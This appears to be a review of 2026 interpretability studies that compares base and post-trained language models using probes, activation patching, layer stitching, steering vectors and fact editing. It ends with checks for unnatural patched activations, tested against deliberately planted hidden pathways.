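Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations of lower and upper layers from a base model and a model trained from it. Zhou took the first token on which the two models disagreed and measured the gap between the logits of the new model's choice and the base model's choice. Let Δ_B be the change in this gap from switching to the new upper layers when the lower layers come from the base model, and Δ_D the same change when the lower layers are new too. The interaction is

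C = Δ_D − Δ_B

If C is near zero, the new upper layers work about equally well with either set of lower layers. If C is positive, they depend on the changes to the lower layers.

In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, Δ_B averaged 0.76 logits and Δ_D averaged 2.44, so C was 1.68. The upper layers had less than a third of their effect when they received the base model's activations. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on maths, however, the upper layers changed the gap by 3.43 logits with the base model's lower layers and by 3.28 with OpenMath2's own. The effect of a large change in late layers can therefore depend heavily on earlier layers or hardly at all, and a depth profile of similarity scores can't distinguish these cases.

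Zhou also trained pairs of models on identical answers. In each pair, one model learned to produce an answer format when asked in ordinary language, and the other learned to produce it when given a made-up code. Learning the codes raised C by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the same target behaviour can involve different dependencies between layers.

Combining checkpoints may itself disrupt a model. To control for this, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also transferred activations between checkpoints for an unchanged input and subtracted the effect. It tested whether later training stages give a model a carry digit for arithmetic that only its own upper layers can use. This interaction was close to zero at both layers tested. The patch favoured the expected new digit in 42.2% of cases but never produced the complete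 new answer, so the carry may be spread over more tokens or layers than the patch covered.

### Authorship judgments before and after post-training

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) combined probes, patching and stitching to test whether post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes what a model represents or how it uses those representations to answer. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, classified 641 German texts (chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries) as written by a person or an AI.

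For each text, Laubrock subtracted the log probability of answering "human" from that of answering "AI", then converted the AUC of these scores to d′. A negative d′ means that human texts tended to score as more AI-like than AI texts did. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain this, because it doesn't affect d′.

Probes separated the two kinds of text well. At two thirds of the models' depth, the probes' median d′ was 1.35 for chats, 2.66 for newspaper segments and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' answers separated the texts much less well, often with a d′ below zero. For example, post-trained Qwen3 8B's answers had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper segments.

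When the prompt was kept the same, post-training lowered the answers' d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change across the six model families was −0.34 (95% interval −0.56 to −0.11). When Laubrock averaged over three versions of the prompt, the mean change was −0.29, but d′ fell with every version in only eight of the 18 comparisons. Post-training therefore lowered d′ on average, but not for every model and kind of text.

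The gap between probes and answers is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem. The probes learned from labelled examples of each kind of text, while the models received none. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes. The useful cues also differed between kinds of text. In the Gemma and Qwen models, a probe trained on newspaper segments ranked chats in the wrong order, so a model that always relies on the same cues could do well on one kind of text and badly on the other.

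#### Probe transfer

To see what had changed inside the models, Laubrock trained probes on each version and tested them on the other. The transfer deficit is the d′ lost compared with a probe trained and tested on the same version. At the tokens of the text, the deficit averaged across models was at most 0.15 at every depth. Many of these probes had the highest d′ the data allowed, which can hide a loss. Probes on the chats had more room to decline, and the largest deficit there was 0.16.

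At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average deficit was 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. That alone would be consistent with information moving to a different direction. But in four of the six families, probes trained afresh at this position also did worse after post-training:

| Model | Change in d′, newspaper segments | Change in d′, textbook summaries |
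|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.57 | −0.47 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.41 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3 8B | no decline reported | −0.38 |

Some of the information had become harder to recover where these models form their answers, so a change in how they use the same information may not fully explain why their answers got worse.

#### Where the change sits

Laubrock used patching and stitching on OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, whose developers had released intermediate checkpoints. On textbook summaries, supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the decline in d′, lowering it from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus.

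Patching the base model's activations into the fine-tuned Apertus at layer 16 of 32 left d′ at −0.11 when the patch covered the tokens of the text. Patching the tokens after the text, which contain the question and the cue to answer, restored d′ to 0.41. The reverse patch, from the fine-tuned model into the base model, lowered the base model's d′ from 0.43 to −0.42. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

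In Apertus, patching the fine-tuned model's activations at the text tokens into the base model reproduced 22% to 46% of the decline at layers 2 to 12. In OLMo 2, it reproduced none of the decline at any layer. From layer 14 upward, the tokens after the text carried the difference in both models. Those tokens had already taken in information from the text at lower layers, so the patch locates the difference at that layer but doesn't identify the computation that produced it.

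Stitching traced the change to early-layer weights. When Apertus used the base model's first eight layers and the fine-tuned model's remaining 24, d′ was 0.59, and with the sources reversed, it was −0.50. Both values lie outside the range of the two original models, so some of the effect comes from the combination itself. On a factual task that fine-tuning had barely changed, the stitched models behaved much like the originals. But the models did well on that task, and stitching may more easily disturb judgments near chance.

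### The opposite result for negated statements

Laubrock also asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The highest possible d′ was 4.54, and the probes were at or near it throughout:

| Model | Answers before | Answers after | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
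| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Post-training greatly improved the answers of four models. The Gemma results are less certain because the base Gemma models assigned about a quarter or less of their probability to the words "True" and "False".

The ordinary probes were perfect both before and after fine-tuning, so they couldn't show whether the representation had improved. In a stricter test, a probe was trained on simple statements without "not" and applied to negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this probe ranked negated statements in the wrong order, with a d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. After fine-tuning it ranked them correctly, with a d′ of 0.69 and 3.05, so the direction that separated true from false simple statements now also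 separated true from false negated ones.

Patching confirmed that the representation of the statement itself had changed, especially in OLMo 2. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations at the statement's tokens into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement, and the base model's upper layers could use them correctly. The maximum at any layer was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. From about the middle of the network upward, the tokens after the statement carried the improvement in all four models.

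The result in OLMo 2 was similar when the statement came before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how the model encodes a negated statement even before it processes the question. Whether a change appears to be in what the model represents or in how it uses that information can therefore depend on the layer. For example, a better representation at layer 12 may look like better use of information at layer 20.

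#### What new labels teach

The direction of these changes may depend on the training data. Laubrock found thousands of true-or-false tasks in the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but no tasks about whether an AI had written a text. To test this, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of news articles' authorship, labeled either correctly or at random.

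Models trained with correct labels had a d′ of 2.18 on newspaper segments and 1.39 on textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 for models trained with random labels. On chats, the correctly trained models had a d′ of −0.58, worse than the −0.21 from random labels. Their answers on individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a news probe fitted to the base model. The models had apparently learned to use cues that they already represented, even where those cues were misleading.

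The random labels shifted the models' representations but had little effect on behaviour. On newspaper segments, they increased the transfer deficit at the last token to 0.86, compared with 0.22 for models trained on the conversations alone, yet the answers' d′ was −0.06 in both cases.

### Whether later steps follow an edited state

A stricter test is whether the model uses an edited value correctly in later steps. Suppose a model is keeping a running total of 3, and someone edits its activations to represent 7. The model should then write 9 if the next instruction is to add 2, and 6 if it is to subtract 1. An edit that only pushes the model toward writing "9" would pass the addition check but fail the subtraction check.

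Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built such a test with two small systems of eight states. Each state has a visible part, which depends only on which moves have occurred, and a hidden bit, which also depends on their order. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state after every move. They then edited the activation at a written hidden bit without changing the text:

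h̃ = h + Π(μ(s̃) − μ(s))

Here μ(s) is the mean activation for the original state, μ(s̃) is the mean activation for a state with the opposite hidden bit, and Π projects the difference onto a chosen 16-dimensional subspace.

The rules determine what should follow from the edited state. In test cases where the original and edited states lead to different results, the model's prediction matched the edited state 80% of the time in one system and 91% in the other. Editing equally large subspaces chosen at random, or at right angles to the first, produced a match about 2% of the time. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction generally changed accordingly. In Mistral-7B, predictions matched the edited state 93% and 94% of the time.

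#### Function vectors and natural activations

Shih and colleagues then asked whether ordinary steering works the same way. They used function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with correct examples of a task. Adding the vector to a prompt with scrambled examples can make the model perform the task. If the vector recreates the activation that correct examples produce, then copying in that activation should also work, as should adding the vector scaled to the size of the change that correct examples produce.

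They tested present-to-past conversion in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model, with 64 new prompts each. The reference was the gain from copying the natural activation of the prompt's last token at the steered layer and every later one. The table gives each intervention's effect as a share of that gain:

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the natural activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
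| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at its usual size | 54% | 82% |

At its usual size, the function vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. It therefore worked without recreating the natural activation at that layer. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same length had effects of 61% to 67%, so the effect there wasn't specific to the task. In Llama, no comparison direction had an effect above 9%.

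These results don't rule out a natural task state elsewhere. After a one-layer patch, later layers can still use the scrambled examples at earlier tokens, and the state may be spread over several positions. The experiment also used one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

#### Edited facts in multi-step questions

Fact editing raises the same issue. If an edit changes a person's citizenship, the model should also give a different answer when asked who leads that person's country. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) found that ROME, an earlier editing method, often failed at this. After editing, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of questions that required further steps.

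Their own method, MCircKE, identifies the connections involved in multi-step reasoning, then trains only the weights along them. It scored 73.9% on direct questions and 49.0% on multi-step ones.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the edited fact inside the model with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers and ranks the possible next tokens. They tracked the new intermediate answer, which would be the new country in the citizenship example. Its median rank at the final layer improved from 1,072 before editing to 34 afterwards, which they take as evidence that the new fact has become part of the model's reasoning. At the final layer, however, the logit lens gives the model's ordinary next-token ranking. The improvement shows that the new answer became more available, but the multi-step accuracy is better evidence that later steps use it.

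### When patched activations are unlike natural ones

All these tests assume that the model can process an altered activation normally. Grant and colleagues show why it may not. Suppose the natural activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre.

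They found such departures in practice with three common methods: patching along mean differences, replacing activations with sparse-autoencoder reconstructions, and distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns which subspace holds a variable so that researchers can swap its value between runs. A departure is harmless to many claims if it lies in the behavioural null-space, but harmful if it triggers a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. An unnatural pathway may not matter to someone who only wants to control a model, but it should matter to someone explaining the model's normal computation.

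One remedy is to train the intervention with a penalty that keeps altered activations closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues reduced departures from natural activations this way in a 7-billion-parameter model without losing accuracy, but the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, instead flags unusual activations by their Mahalanobis distance from natural ones:

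D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

where a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the natural ones. By default it flags a distance above 2. As written, this threshold is far too low for long vectors, because the average of D² over natural activations equals the number of coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, a typical natural activation is about 64 from the mean. The library also labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is large enough, which doesn't establish that the effect came from an unnatural pathway.

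In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested such checks by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, but some interventions triggered them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

Distance from natural activations was often misleading. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation identified false successes worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46. The false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones, perhaps because a planted pathway could change the answer after a small shift in the activations. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results across models and tasks.

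Liu and Chen got better results from a check on later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron in the multilayer perceptrons within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. For planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, this check had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00. It was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, with AUCs of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

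In the same models without planted pathways, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. However, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to hold the genuine signal, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement at the last token of Qwen2.5-7B depended on neurons outside their usual ranges. The low rate for standard interventions is evidence only against pathways that depend on such neurons, because the same check caught at most 2.6% of the false successes that relied on unusual combinations.
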